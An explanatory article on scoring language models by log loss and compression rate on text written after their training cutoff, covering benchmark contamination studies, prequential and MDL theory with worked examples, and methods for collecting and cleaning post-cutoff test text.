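# Measuring language models by how well they predict text written after their training cutoff

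## Why score a model on text it cannot have seen

A language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Evaluators usually test these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. An alternative is to give the model text written after its developers gathered the training data, and to score it higher the more probability it gave to each word that followed. This method needs no questions or answer key, and its main advantage is that the model cannot have memorised the text during training.

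### How a model assigns probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters that a program called a tokenizer cuts from a text. A common English word and the space before it usually form one token, while a rare word may take three or four. At each position, the model computes a number for every token in the tokenizer's fixed vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The model then adds the true next token to the context and repeats the process for the next position. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities that the model assigned to the true tokens.

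In training, developers run this procedure over a vast collection of text and adjust the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) so that the true next token gets more probability. A model with only this training is a base model. Most developers then use post-training to turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions or a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the training data. Developers often publish a cutoff date, but it can differ from the real one. Post-cutoff text is text first written after the training cutoff of every model in a comparison.

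### How memory passes for ability

A model's training data is contaminated when it contains test material or near copies of it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common ways this happens. Web crawlers pick up the benchmark's files. Blog posts and worked solutions repeat the questions. Datasets for instruction training contain questions similar to the test's, and some developers add test items to climb a leaderboard.

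SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects, and a model passes a problem when its code change passes tests it never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter was added in about version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then probed three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash output the fix, including line numbers. A pass on such a task is partly evidence that the model remembers the project's history,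 and OpenAI stopped reporting the score.

### How large the effect is

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues made an early broad estimate of how much contamination raises benchmark scores in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024). They searched the training data of two model families, Meta's Llama 1 and the open Pythia models, for strings that also occur in 13 benchmarks. They estimated each model's performance gain by subtracting its score on the clean items, those without such matches, from its score on the full benchmark. The largest Llama model gained 18 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The larger Pythia models gained roughly 2 to 8 points. On three benchmarks no model gained anything measurable, although up to about half the items in two of them overlapped with the training data.

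These figures are correlational, so the gap may exist because items that circulate widely on the web are easier. For each model and benchmark, Singh and colleagues also chose the overlap threshold that made the gap statistically clearest, which raises the estimates. The models are now old.

String matching also misses reworded copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for items that pose the same task as a test item in different words. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in their CodeForces test set and for every problem in MBPP, another programming benchmark. The best single filter in ordinary use removed 6.5% of the duplicates. They then trained models on artificial duplicates of half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, at a rate of 4 items in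 10,000, their estimate of how common duplicates are in general. Accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR itself, so the experiment shows what duplicates at that rate would do to a benchmark, but not how much any real model gained on MuSR.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, asked whether contamination changes models' rankings as well as their scores. If every model has memorised a benchmark to the same degree, all the scores rise together and the order stays the same. Only differential contamination, which helps one model more than its rivals, can distort a ranking. To detect it, they compared each model's accuracy on the original wording of a question with its accuracy on a paraphrase. A model that has memorised the question but lacks the skill to answer it should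 do worse on the paraphrase. They tested 47 public models on four benchmarks and confirmed differential contamination in 3 of the 188 model-benchmark pairs, using a second set of freshly written questions. The rankings on the original wording and on the paraphrases had a rank correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

A null result like this is weak evidence unless the audit can detect contamination, so Xiao and Cheng checked it against data on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. One of these fell 17 places on a mathematics benchmark when the scoring switched to paraphrases, while a control model trained only on legitimate material did not fall. The paraphrase test missed models trained on the paraphrases themselves, but the test with freshly written questions detected them. Xiao and Cheng say that a developer can evade the audit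 on purpose, and that reinforcement learning in reasoning models can hide memorisation from it. The 47 models they tested come from families such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and none is much newer than 2024.

The popular argument for a new measure, that leaked test questions have made model rankings unreliable, has little support for ordinary public models of that generation. Someone who only wants to know which of two such models is better can keep using the old benchmarks, preferably alongside paraphrased versions. The remaining case for a new measure is narrower but still seems good. Scores on the old benchmarks are misleading as absolute measures of skill, which a developer needs when deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous level. Deliberate contamination is also still hard to detect, and reasoning models have since become the norm.

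Answer keys can also be wrong, even when a model has not memorized them. Scoring a model on raw text avoids such errors because there is no answer key. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor benchmark in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after an audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken, many because their tests rejected correct solutions.

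### Log loss, bits per byte and compression rate

The score is based on log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the text that came next. In base 2, a token given probability 1/2 has a log loss of one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds one bit. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each successive token, so the text's log loss is the sum of the log losses of its tokens.

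A tokenizer might split the sentence "Snow fell last night" into four tokens, where each token after the first includes the space before it. The probabilities here are invented.

| Token | Size in bytes | Probability | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 4 | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| fell | 5 | 1/16 | 4 |
| last | 5 | 1/8 | 3 |
| night | 6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Whole sentence | 20 | 1/262,144 | 18 |

The first word takes many bits because almost anything can open a sentence. Bits per byte is the total log loss in bits divided by the size of the text in bytes, here 18/20, or 0.9. A byte holds eight bits, so the uncompressed sentence takes up 160 bits. The compression rate is therefore 18/160, or 11.25%, which is the bits per byte divided by 8 and expressed as a percentage. A second model that gave "fell" a probability of 1/4 would have a total log loss of 16 bits, which is 0.8 bits per byte and a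 compression rate of 10%. Lower is better on both measures.

Dividing by bytes makes scores comparable between models that use different tokenizers. If another tokenizer split "night" into two tokens and the total stayed at 18 bits, the average would drop from 4.5 bits per token to 3.6, although the prediction had not improved. The text is 20 bytes long under any tokenizer. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026), a public benchmark of newly published text, reports compression rate for this reason.

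A language model can literally compress text, because arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a program that shrinks files without losing information. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the slice for "Snow", which is 1/1,024 wide, divides that slice among the possible second tokens, keeps the part for "fell", and continues this way through the text. After four tokens the remaining slice is 1/262,144 wide, and a binary fraction of about 18 digits is enough to mark a point inside it. Those digits are the compressed file. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions, checks at each step which slice contains the point, and recovers the sentence exactly. The length of the file therefore equals the log loss to within a bit or two, and a model that gives the true text more probability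 produces a shorter file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that, for the same reason, training a model to lower log loss is also training it to maximize compression. Evaluators need only the ideal length, so they add up the log losses without writing the file.

Delétang and colleagues compressed a billion bytes of English Wikipedia as it stood in March 2006. Gzip, a standard compression program, reduced the text to 32.3% of its size (about 2.6 bits per byte). Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, reduced it to 8.3% (about 0.66 bits per byte), even though it received the text in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes and gzip could look back over 32 kilobytes. The 8.3% leaves out the model's weights, which fill about 140 gigabytes and would make the compressed file about 140 times the size of the original. Whether to count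 them depends on the purpose, and comparisons of predictive skill normally don't. The more serious problem here is that Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so nobody can tell from the 8.3% how much is prediction and how much is recall.

Test set contamination seems to distort log loss more easily than accuracy. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with written solutions. They used the models trained on clean data to estimate the log loss that such training would approach with unlimited computing power. With a single copy of the test set in the training data, almost all the models scored below that estimate. Accuracy on the same problems hardly changed with ten copies or fewer and jumped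 at around a hundred, so an evaluator checking only accuracy would have missed contamination that had already made the log loss misleading.

The largest of these models had only 344 million weights, which is small by current standards, and Schaeffer and colleagues trained only one model per setting. Further training on fresh text also eroded the advantage, sooner in the larger models. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) likewise reports that the effect of contamination on benchmark accuracy grows with repetition and fades with further training, though some of the effect persisted after 144 repetitions. A single stray copy may therefore have much less effect on a frontier model, but evaluators who score by log loss still have more reason than most to use only unseen text.

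### Where unseen text can come from

The standard way to get unseen test text is a held-out split, a random part of the collected text that developers set aside before training. This works well for tuning one model but badly for comparing models from different companies, because each company splits its own collection, and text that one held out may be in another's training data. Text on the web is also repeated across pages, so near copies of a held-out page often remain in the training part.

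Web crawlers don't collect private text, which its owner has never published. But it stays out of training data only if everyone with access keeps it out, and outsiders cannot check that they did. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, disclosed such a failure in a footnote about Grok 4.5, a model that SpaceXAI trained alongside Cursor and released in July 2026 (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). An earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase had accidentally entered the training data and gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, the company's own benchmark, though Cursor could not say how large the advantage was.

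Text written after a model's training cutoff does not have to be kept secret, because the model should not have trained on it. Anyone can collect it, publish it and let others repeat the measurement. The method depends on accurate dates, though. A page dated this month may reprint a text from years ago, and a developer may have kept adding data after the stated cutoff. Tan and colleagues therefore say that they cannot guarantee that their texts are absent from training. The next generation of models will also train on whatever the evaluators publish, so every round of testing needs a new collection.

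### Two claims about the score

People who favour this measure make two claims for it. The first is that the score is a valid measure of capability, because a model that predicts new text better is also better at the things people want models to do. The usual evidence is a correlation. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports that models which compress text better also tend to score higher on benchmarks of knowledge, code and mathematics. The second claim is that nobody can game the score, because nobody can train on text that does not exist yet. The name "Uncheatable Eval" is a direct statement of this claim, but Tan and colleagues promise only a lower risk of contamination.

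Either claim could be false even if the other is true. A developer might obey every rule and still lower the log loss by training heavily on the stock phrases of news reports and software licences, which would improve the model's predictions of boilerplate and little else. A correlation that holds across models whose developers ignored the score could also weaken once developers have a reason to raise it.

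## What the theory of sequential prediction guarantees

Statisticians worked out how to score a running series of forecasts decades before anyone scored language models this way. Their theory strongly supports a narrow version of the claim that nobody can game the score. It gives almost no support to the claim that the score measures capability, because capability does not appear in the mathematics.

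### The prequential principle

In 1984 the statistician A. Philip Dawid proposed the prequential ("predictive sequential") approach to statistics. A forecaster states probabilities for the next event, sees the outcome, and then forecasts the event after that. Dawid's prequential principle is that an assessment of the forecaster should depend only on the probabilities it stated and the events that followed. The assessment should ignore the forecaster's method and any forecasts it would have made if events had gone differently.

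Forecasters with very different methods and computing resources, such as a language model and an old-fashioned compression program, can be compared on equal terms if they assign their probabilities before the outcome is revealed. The evaluator needs the text and the probabilities, but doesn't need a theory of how people write. A language model reading a news article meets this timing condition at every token, because it gives its probabilities before the true token joins its context.

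### Why the logarithmic score rewards honest probabilities

The principle does not specify how to turn a probability and an outcome into a score, and some natural-looking rules reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that the next word of a weather report is "snow" with probability 75% and "rain" with probability 25%. The table shows the average score the forecaster should expect for four stated probabilities of "snow". Log loss is in bits, and lower is better. In the last column, the score is the probability stated for the word that came, and higher is better.

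| Stated probability of "snow" | Expected log loss | Expected simple award |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 75% (honest) | 0.811 | 0.625 |
| 90% | 0.944 | 0.700 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.750 |

The forecaster does best by claiming certainty under the simple award, but by reporting the honest 75% under log loss, where claiming certainty brings an infinite loss if the word turns out to be "rain". Accuracy, the usual benchmark score, would be the same for forecasts of 75%, 90% and 100%, because "snow" is the top guess in all of them.

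Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest probabilities earn the best expected score. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* shows that log loss meets this condition through the information inequality, which states that if outcomes follow the probabilities P, any other set of probabilities Q has a higher expected log loss than P. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) points out that log loss is essentially the only proper rule that is also local, meaning that the score depends only on the probability given to what happened. Evaluators therefore need only one number per token, the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared.

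Log loss can also be interpreted in terms of money, which helps with the proofs below. Suppose a gambler bets their whole fortune on each successive word, dividing it among the possible words in proportion to a model's probabilities. Each one-bit reduction in the model's total log loss then doubles the gambler's final fortune.

### Entropy and divergence

Let P(x) be the probability that the source of the text produces the text x, and let Q(x) be the probability that the model gives it. For any text,

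−log₂ Q(x) = −log₂ P(x) + log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

Averaging both sides over the texts that the source produces gives

expected log loss = entropy of the source + divergence of the model from the source.

The entropy is the expected log loss of a predictor whose probabilities equal P. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the number of bits by which the model's expected loss exceeds the entropy, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match P exactly. The forecaster who states 90% for "snow" has an expected loss of 0.944 bits, which is 0.811 bits of entropy plus 0.133 bits of divergence.

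Nobody knows the entropy of written English. Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter, and from their guesses he could only place the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, for an alphabet of 26 letters and the space (Mahoney, 2006, *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*). Mahoney adds that there is no direct way to compute the entropy of a text benchmark. A model that scores 0.70 bits per byte could therefore be close to the lowest achievable score or well above it.

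We can learn about the models only from the difference between their scores, because the entropy of the text is the same for both models when they read the same text, and it cancels in the subtraction. The difference is still hard to interpret. Suppose one model scores 0.70 bits per byte and another 0.65. The better model would have removed half of the other's avoidable loss if the entropy were 0.60, but only an eighth if it were 0.30. A 7% lower loss therefore gives little idea of how much better a model is. The entropy also doesn't cancel if the models read different texts, since a month of election results and a month of software licences have different entropies.

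The source distribution P is also an idealisation. Millions of people writing for different reasons may not produce text that follows one fixed probability distribution, so P may not exist. Splitting the expected score into entropy and divergence is still the clearest way to see why an absolute score means so little.

### Two-part and prequential codes

Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length (MDL) principle in 1978 as a way to choose between explanations of the same data. A flexible enough family of models always contains one that fits perfectly because it gives probability 1 to exactly these data. Rissanen therefore also counted the bits needed to describe the model. In his two-part code, a sender transmits a model and then the data, encoded using that model's probabilities. The best model is the one with the smallest total number of bits. The model that gives the data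 probability 1 saves no bits overall, because its description has to contain the data.

The prequential code, which goes back to separate 1984 papers by Rissanen and Dawid, lets a sender transmit data without also sending a description of the model. The sender and receiver agree on a learning rule in advance. The sender encodes the first item using the rule's first prediction, the receiver decodes it, and both use the rule to update their predictions before the second item. They repeat this for each item, so their predictions always match.

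For example, Laplace's rule can be applied to eight coin tosses, six of which are heads. After n tosses with h heads, the rule gives the next toss a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of being heads, which is the fraction of heads so far after adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail.

| Toss | Heads so far | Outcome | Probability given to it | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | head | 1/2 | 1.00 |
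| 2 | 1 of 1 | head | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 2 of 2 | tail | 1/4 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | head | 3/5 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 3 of 4 | head | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 4 of 5 | head | 5/7 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 5 of 6 | tail | 1/4 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 5 of 7 | head | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| All eight | | | 1/252 | 7.98 |

The eight probabilities multiply to 1/252, so the total is log₂ 252, or 7.98 bits. Any other order of six heads and two tails gives the same total. The number 252 is 9 × 28 because Laplace's rule in effect assigns equal probability to the nine possible head counts, from 0 to 8, and then to the 28 possible orders of six heads and two tails.

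Someone who already knew the result would choose a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. This coin has a log loss of 0.415 bits on each of the six heads and 2 bits on each of the two tails, for a total of 6.49 bits. The total for Laplace's rule is 1.49 bits higher. This difference is its regret relative to the best coin chosen in hindsight.

A simple two-part code does worse. The sender needs log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, to state the number of heads and another 6.49 to encode the tosses using a coin with the matching bias. The total of 9.66 bits is more than the eight needed to list the tosses without a model. The code is wasteful because the second part reserves codewords for sequences with other numbers of heads, even though the receiver already knows there are six. Stating the coin's bias more coarsely would take fewer bits.

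Regret grows slowly with the number of observations, n. For well-behaved families of models with k adjustable parameters, Grünwald and Roos give it as (k/2) log₂ n plus a constant. With one parameter and eight tosses, the first term is 1.5 bits, close to the 1.49 bits in the example. With 800 tosses and 600 heads, the regret of Laplace's rule is still only about 4.7 bits, on top of 649 bits for the best coin. Not knowing the bias at the start therefore adds very little per toss over a long sequence.

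This result requires a learning rule that gives every possible outcome some probability. A rule that predicted with the raw frequency of heads would have given the tail on toss 3 a probability of zero, and its total loss would be infinite. The formula also requires far more observations than parameters, so nobody can use it to calculate the regret of a language model with tens of billions of weights.

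The prequential code works for neural networks even where the formula does not. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) applied it to MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. A network encodes a batch of labels, trains on them, and then encodes the next batch. The labels took 4.10 kilobits in total, about 2% of their original size, and the trained network classified 99.5% of the test images correctly. A variational code, which includes an approximate description of the weights, needed six times as many bits. A network with a huge number of weights can therefore give a short description of its data, provided the length counts the bits used to encode the labels as the network learns, not the bits needed to store its weights.

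### Learners and frozen models

Full prequential coding measures how fast a learner learns. The total code length includes every mistake the learner made early on, when it had seen little data, so a learner that needs fewer examples to predict well gets a shorter code.

Published leaderboards that test models on new text use frozen-model scoring, in which the weights stay the same throughout the test. A frozen model can still adapt a little within a document, because it has the earlier text in its context. By the second page, it may pick up an unusual name or the author's habits. It then starts the next document from the same weights, without this adaptation.

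On the eight tosses, a frozen predictor that always gives heads 75% scores 6.49 bits, one that always gives 50% scores 8, and Laplace's rule scores 7.98. The frozen 75% predictor scores best because its fixed probability happened to suit the coin. Laplace's rule starts with no knowledge of the coin and learns from the tosses, and after eight of them it has barely beaten the 50% predictor. On a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, it would soon overtake the frozen 75% predictor, but the score of 6.49 doesn't show this.

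Both methods satisfy Dawid's principle, since both score predictions made before the outcomes. But they measure different things, and an evaluator cannot tell from the scores of frozen models which of two models would learn faster from next month's text if their developers kept training them.

### Whether to charge for the weights

A receiver cannot decode a compressed text without the model, so *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* notes that, strictly speaking, the total compressed size should include the model's weights. Tan and colleagues leave the weights out of the scores on Uncheatable Eval. This is correct for new text, although it looks as if it favors large models.

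Mahoney explains that if the decompressor's size didn't count, an entrant in a compression contest could put a copy of the test file inside the decompressor and "compress" the file to nothing. The best-known contest that counts the decompressor is the Hutter Prize, which the AI researcher Marcus Hutter funds. Its *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* asks entrants to compress a fixed one-gigabyte extract of Wikipedia. The record, set in September 2024, is 110,793,128 bytes, or 11.1% of the original. Delétang and colleagues measured 8.3% for Chinchilla 70B on the same billion bytes, but that result could not win because the model's weights would count too.

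*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that if a model is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte, it must compress about 800 terabytes of text before the savings offset its extra size. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and dividing by 0.01 bits per byte gives 800 trillion bytes. The prize's file is 800,000 times smaller than that, so the rule excludes nearly every modern language model.

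Text written after the developers fixed a model's weights cannot be hidden in those weights, so there is no need to prevent this by counting the bits that describe the model. The coding argument leads to the same conclusion. In a two-part code, the sender chooses a model after looking at the data and has to tell the receiver which one. If both parties agree on one model before the data exist, this takes zero bits. If they agree on a list of M models and the sender later uses the best one, naming it takes log₂ M bits, however large the models are.

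Mahoney knew in 2006 that a secret data set would make it unnecessary to count the decompressor's size in the score, but he decided against one because he wanted anyone to be able to verify the results. Text written after a model's training cutoff also makes this unnecessary, because the model can't have been trained on it, and anyone can use the text to verify the results once it is published.

Testing on new text does not remove every reason for counting a model's size in its score. The Hutter Prize's FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, objects to ordinary test sets partly because the training data often contains near copies of the test material. Text written this month also quotes old articles and reproduces old licences. If the score ignores the size of the weights, a model gets full credit for having stored these passages. Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the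 evaluation, since memorising licences does help a model predict what people write.

The same page recommends another remedy, sequential training. The contestant submits an untrained network and its learning algorithm, and the network trains on the file as it goes along, so only a small program counts towards the size. A network that only memorises does badly, because it cannot predict the next item from what it has stored. Delétang and colleagues likewise mention that a prequential version of their test would count the training script but not the weights. The idea is impractical for comparing commercial language models, because an evaluator would have to repeat each company's training run on data the company does not share.

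Leaving a model's size out of its score does remove the only penalty for being large. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes replacing that penalty with a limit on the computing power entrants may use while predicting. Without such a limit, a leaderboard ranks models by how well they predict, regardless of how much computing power they use.

### Two exact guarantees

Two short proofs support the claim that nobody can game a score on unseen text. Both use the fact that probabilities add up to one. If a model's next-token probabilities add up to one at every step, then its probabilities for all possible texts of a given length also add up to one, so it can give more probability to some texts only by giving less to others.

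A predictor that has not seen the text has at most a 1/2^K chance of achieving a total log loss that is lower than the true source's by K bits or more.

The proof uses the ratio Q(x)/P(x), which equals 2^K when the model leads the source by K bits. When this ratio is averaged over the texts the source produces, each text x contributes P(x) times Q(x)/P(x), which is Q(x). The values of Q(x) add up to at most 1, so the average ratio is at most 1. The ratio is never negative, so it can reach 2^K with probability at most 1/2^K, because otherwise those texts alone would push the average above 1.

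The ratio is the fortune of a gambler who starts with one euro and bets according to Q against a bookmaker whose odds are exactly right. The gambler has no expected profit, so large fortunes must be rare. The bound holds even if the gambler can stop when the fortune is largest.

A lead of 10 bits has a probability of at most 1 in 1,024, and a lead of 20 bits has a probability of less than one in a million. On a test of a million bytes, 20 bits is 0.00002 bits per byte, too little to show up on a leaderboard. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* proves the bound for the special case of a fair coin, where any code designed in advance has only a tiny probability of compressing the tosses by much.

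Evaluators can rarely use the luck bound to detect cheating, because they do not know the true source of natural text. Random strings are an exception. If a new web page contains a freshly generated 64-bit key, the true source needs 64 bits to encode it. A model that needs only 40 bits has a 24-bit lead, which would happen by luck less than once in 16 million cases, so it is much more likely that the model had access to the key.

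Picking the best of M models after the test gains at most log₂ M bits over a mixture of the same models that was fixed before the test.

The mixture gives each text the average of the M probabilities, Q̄(x) = [Q₁(x) + … + Q_M(x)]/M. A sum of positive numbers is at least as large as its largest term, so Q̄(x) is at least 1/M times the highest probability any model gave the text. Taking the negative base-2 logarithm of both sides shows that the mixture's loss on the text exceeds the best model's by at most log₂ M bits. The proof doesn't assume a true source, and the bound holds for every possible text.

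The mixture is an ordinary step-by-step predictor. It starts with equal weight on all M models and, after each token, multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that token. With two frozen predictors for the eight tosses, one at 50% and one at 75%, the mixture scores 7.06 bits, which is 0.57 bits more than the better predictor and within the permitted log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

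A developer who tries 1,024 versions of a model and reports the best therefore gains at most 10 bits over the mixture. The luck bound also applies to the mixture, because it is a single predictor fixed before the test. Together, the two bounds imply that the best of the 1,024 versions has a probability below one in a million of beating the true source by 30 bits or more. Cherry-picking therefore hardly matters on a long text when models are measured against the true source or the mixture, but it is a serious problem on a benchmark with 200 questions, where one lucky answer moves the score by half a percentage point.

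The proofs hold only under two strict conditions. The probabilities must add up to no more than one, and the predictor must not have seen any of the text beyond the tokens that come before the one it is predicting. Developers and evaluators can break either condition, on purpose or by accident.

The bounds also guarantee less than the word "uncheatable" suggests. Suppose model A needs 700,000 bits for a test text and model B needs 690,000. A mixture of the two needs at most 690,001, so choosing B afterwards gains no more than one bit over the mixture. Neither bound limits the 10,000-bit gap between A and B, which is a difference between two divergences. Two imperfect models can differ by any amount for any reason. B may encode more knowledge about the world, or its developers may have trained it on many press releases. If the source is stable, the law of large numbers ensures that the model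 with the lower expected loss eventually has the lower total loss, by a margin that grows in proportion to the length of the text. How much text this takes for two particular models is a statistical question that the bounds don't answer.

The theory proves that no predictor can expect to score better than the true distribution of the text without having seen the text. It does not prove that a model whose predictions are closer to that distribution is always more capable, since the theory applies equally to a collection of mathematical papers and a file of random passwords.

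### What total loss leaves out

Total loss does not show how a predictor's loss changed along the way. Suppose two learners each go once through 1,000 examples. One loses 2 bits on every example. The other loses 11 bits on each of the first 100 examples and 1 bit on each of the remaining 900. Both lose 2,000 bits in total, but the second has learned something and now loses half as many bits per example as the first.

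In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) isolate the part of the code length that reflects learning. They take the prequential code length of the training labels and subtract the number of bits the final model would need for the same number of fresh examples. The difference is the excess description length. If the last losses are close to the losses on fresh examples, it is 2,000 − 2,000 = 0 bits for the steady learner and 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 bits for the improving one.

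An earlier measure, surplus description length, subtracts the best loss that any model of the family could achieve, which is usually unknown. Donoway and colleagues instead subtract the loss on a test set, which anyone with the training records can compute. They prove that the excess is never negative on average if the examples are independent draws from one distribution and no training step makes the model worse on average. Training far beyond the best stopping point can violate the second condition, and the excess may then turn negative because the model has become worse at predicting.

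Their purpose was to tell whether further training teaches a model a new capability or merely brings out one it already had, which matters for safety because a hidden capability may take very little data to unlock. Two of their toy examples are relevant to scores for new text. A model that trains on random labels has a large total loss but an excess near zero, since there is nothing to learn. Structure that matters only for rare inputs adds little to the average, however important it is. If understanding an argument saves 20 bits at one point in every million bytes, it improves the score by 0.00002 bits per byte, and a better grasp of where commas go could easily improve it more.

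A frozen model has an expected excess of zero on the test text because its weights are not updated on it. Scoring a frozen model therefore cannot show whether it would have learned a lot from the text or nothing.

In a related split, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the information in a data set into structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn, called epiplexity, and content that the observer cannot predict. A configuration file full of random keys has much unpredictable content and almost no structure, while a text or a picture of an animal has both. The simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss, which closely resembles the sum that defines the excess description length.

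The lowest loss a real model can reach is higher than the entropy of the source, and it depends on how much the model can compute. Mahoney's example is a billion zero bytes encrypted with a simple password. A short program can produce the file, so in principle it contains very little information, but it looks random to anyone without the password. New text contains many smaller cases like this, such as checksums and the results of long calculations.

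Finzi and colleagues also report that presenting the same data in a different order sometimes made training loss worse, even though the model learned more structure and did better on tasks unlike its training data. Loss and useful structure can therefore move in opposite directions. But reordering the data changes the prediction task itself, so this result does not show that a lower loss on a common test text is a bad sign. Epiplexity is not a substitute measure of capability either, because, as Finzi and colleagues say, it does not guarantee success on any particular new task.

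Yang, Shi and colleagues come closest to a positive answer in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026). They define regret as the prequential code length of the training labels minus the code length of the same labels under the fully trained network. For networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, they prove that the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, and that a short description limits how much worse the network can do on new examples. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled photographs, the correlation between regret and the gap between training and test performance was above 0.9.

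The result concerns new examples from the same distribution. On a test text, a frozen model's regret in this sense is always zero, because the same weights make every prediction. Computing the quantity that did so well in these experiments requires a record of the training run, so an outsider with only the final model and a new text cannot compute it.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the distribution changes. The paper writes the expected code length of N examples as the length of the model's description plus N times the sum of entropy and divergence. With few examples, the first term dominates and a simple model gives the shortest total. As N grows, more complicated models can give a shorter total because their better predictions save more than their longer descriptions add. The test task was to decide whether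 a handwritten digit was below or above 5. Each image also had a colour that tended to match the right answer and a watermark that showed which group of images it came from.

The networks changed which cues they relied on much as the code lengths predicted. In one set of experiments, they used colour when data were scarce and the digit's shape when there were more data. In another, they began with shape and switched to the watermarks when given enough data. Using the watermarks compressed the available data best, but a network that relied on them could fail on images from a new group. A language model might similarly lower its loss by learning a large news agency's house style, then lose the whole gain when the agency changes its template.

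## Collecting text that no model has been trained on

The guarantees for a score on unseen text hold only if the models have not seen the text. Collectors have to ensure this without access to the companies' training data. Most of their work is finding out when a text was first written and when each model's training data ends.

### Sources and the evaluation window

Tan and colleagues collect five kinds of public text for Uncheatable Eval: fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, and source code with its documentation. They divide these into 14 categories, such as physics papers and Python code, and took 500 samples from each for their July 2026 test. A test built from a single kind of text would mostly favor the model trained most heavily on it.

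The best sources record when each passage first appeared. Wikipedia's page histories show when an editor added a sentence. Preprint servers, where scientists post papers before peer review, usually keep the date of the first version. A news article may show only the date of its latest update. Git, the program most programmers use to track changes to code, stores a date with every change, but it takes that date from the programmer's computer, whose clock can be set wrong.

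The evaluation window can open only after the latest training cutoff among the models being tested. The collector doesn't need to know the exact cutoff of a model whose weights anyone can download, because, as Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMLagBench*, it cannot be later than the model's release date. If a model's files have been public and unchanged since 1 June, its training data cannot include anything first written in July. The release date is a weaker guide for a model that runs only on a company's servers, because the company can update the model without changing its name.

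A one-month window lets the evaluator test a model soon after its release, but coverage of an election or a sports tournament may then make up much of the news sample. A longer window reduces this effect but delays the result.

### Filtering and cleaning

Web pages contain menus, cookie notices and login forms, which are often much older than the page around them and easy to memorise. The collector should extract the main text first and drop pages with little of it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. Tan and colleagues removed samples that were too short or contained abnormal strings of characters.

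They also convert all text to one standard form of Unicode, the system that assigns a number to every character. An "é" can be stored as one character, which takes two bytes, or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, which takes three bytes in total. The two forms look the same to readers, but they differ in size, and one may be more common in a model's training data.

Long documents need a common length limit, because tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Tan and colleagues shorten each sample until it has at most 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenizers, so that every model receives the same text.

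Filters should not depend on the log loss of any model being compared. If a collector drops the documents that model A predicts badly, A's score improves even though the model is unchanged.

### Removing near duplicates

A press release that twenty newspapers print would count twenty times in the score. Tan and colleagues remove such repeats with MinHash, a method for estimating how much two documents overlap without comparing them word by word.

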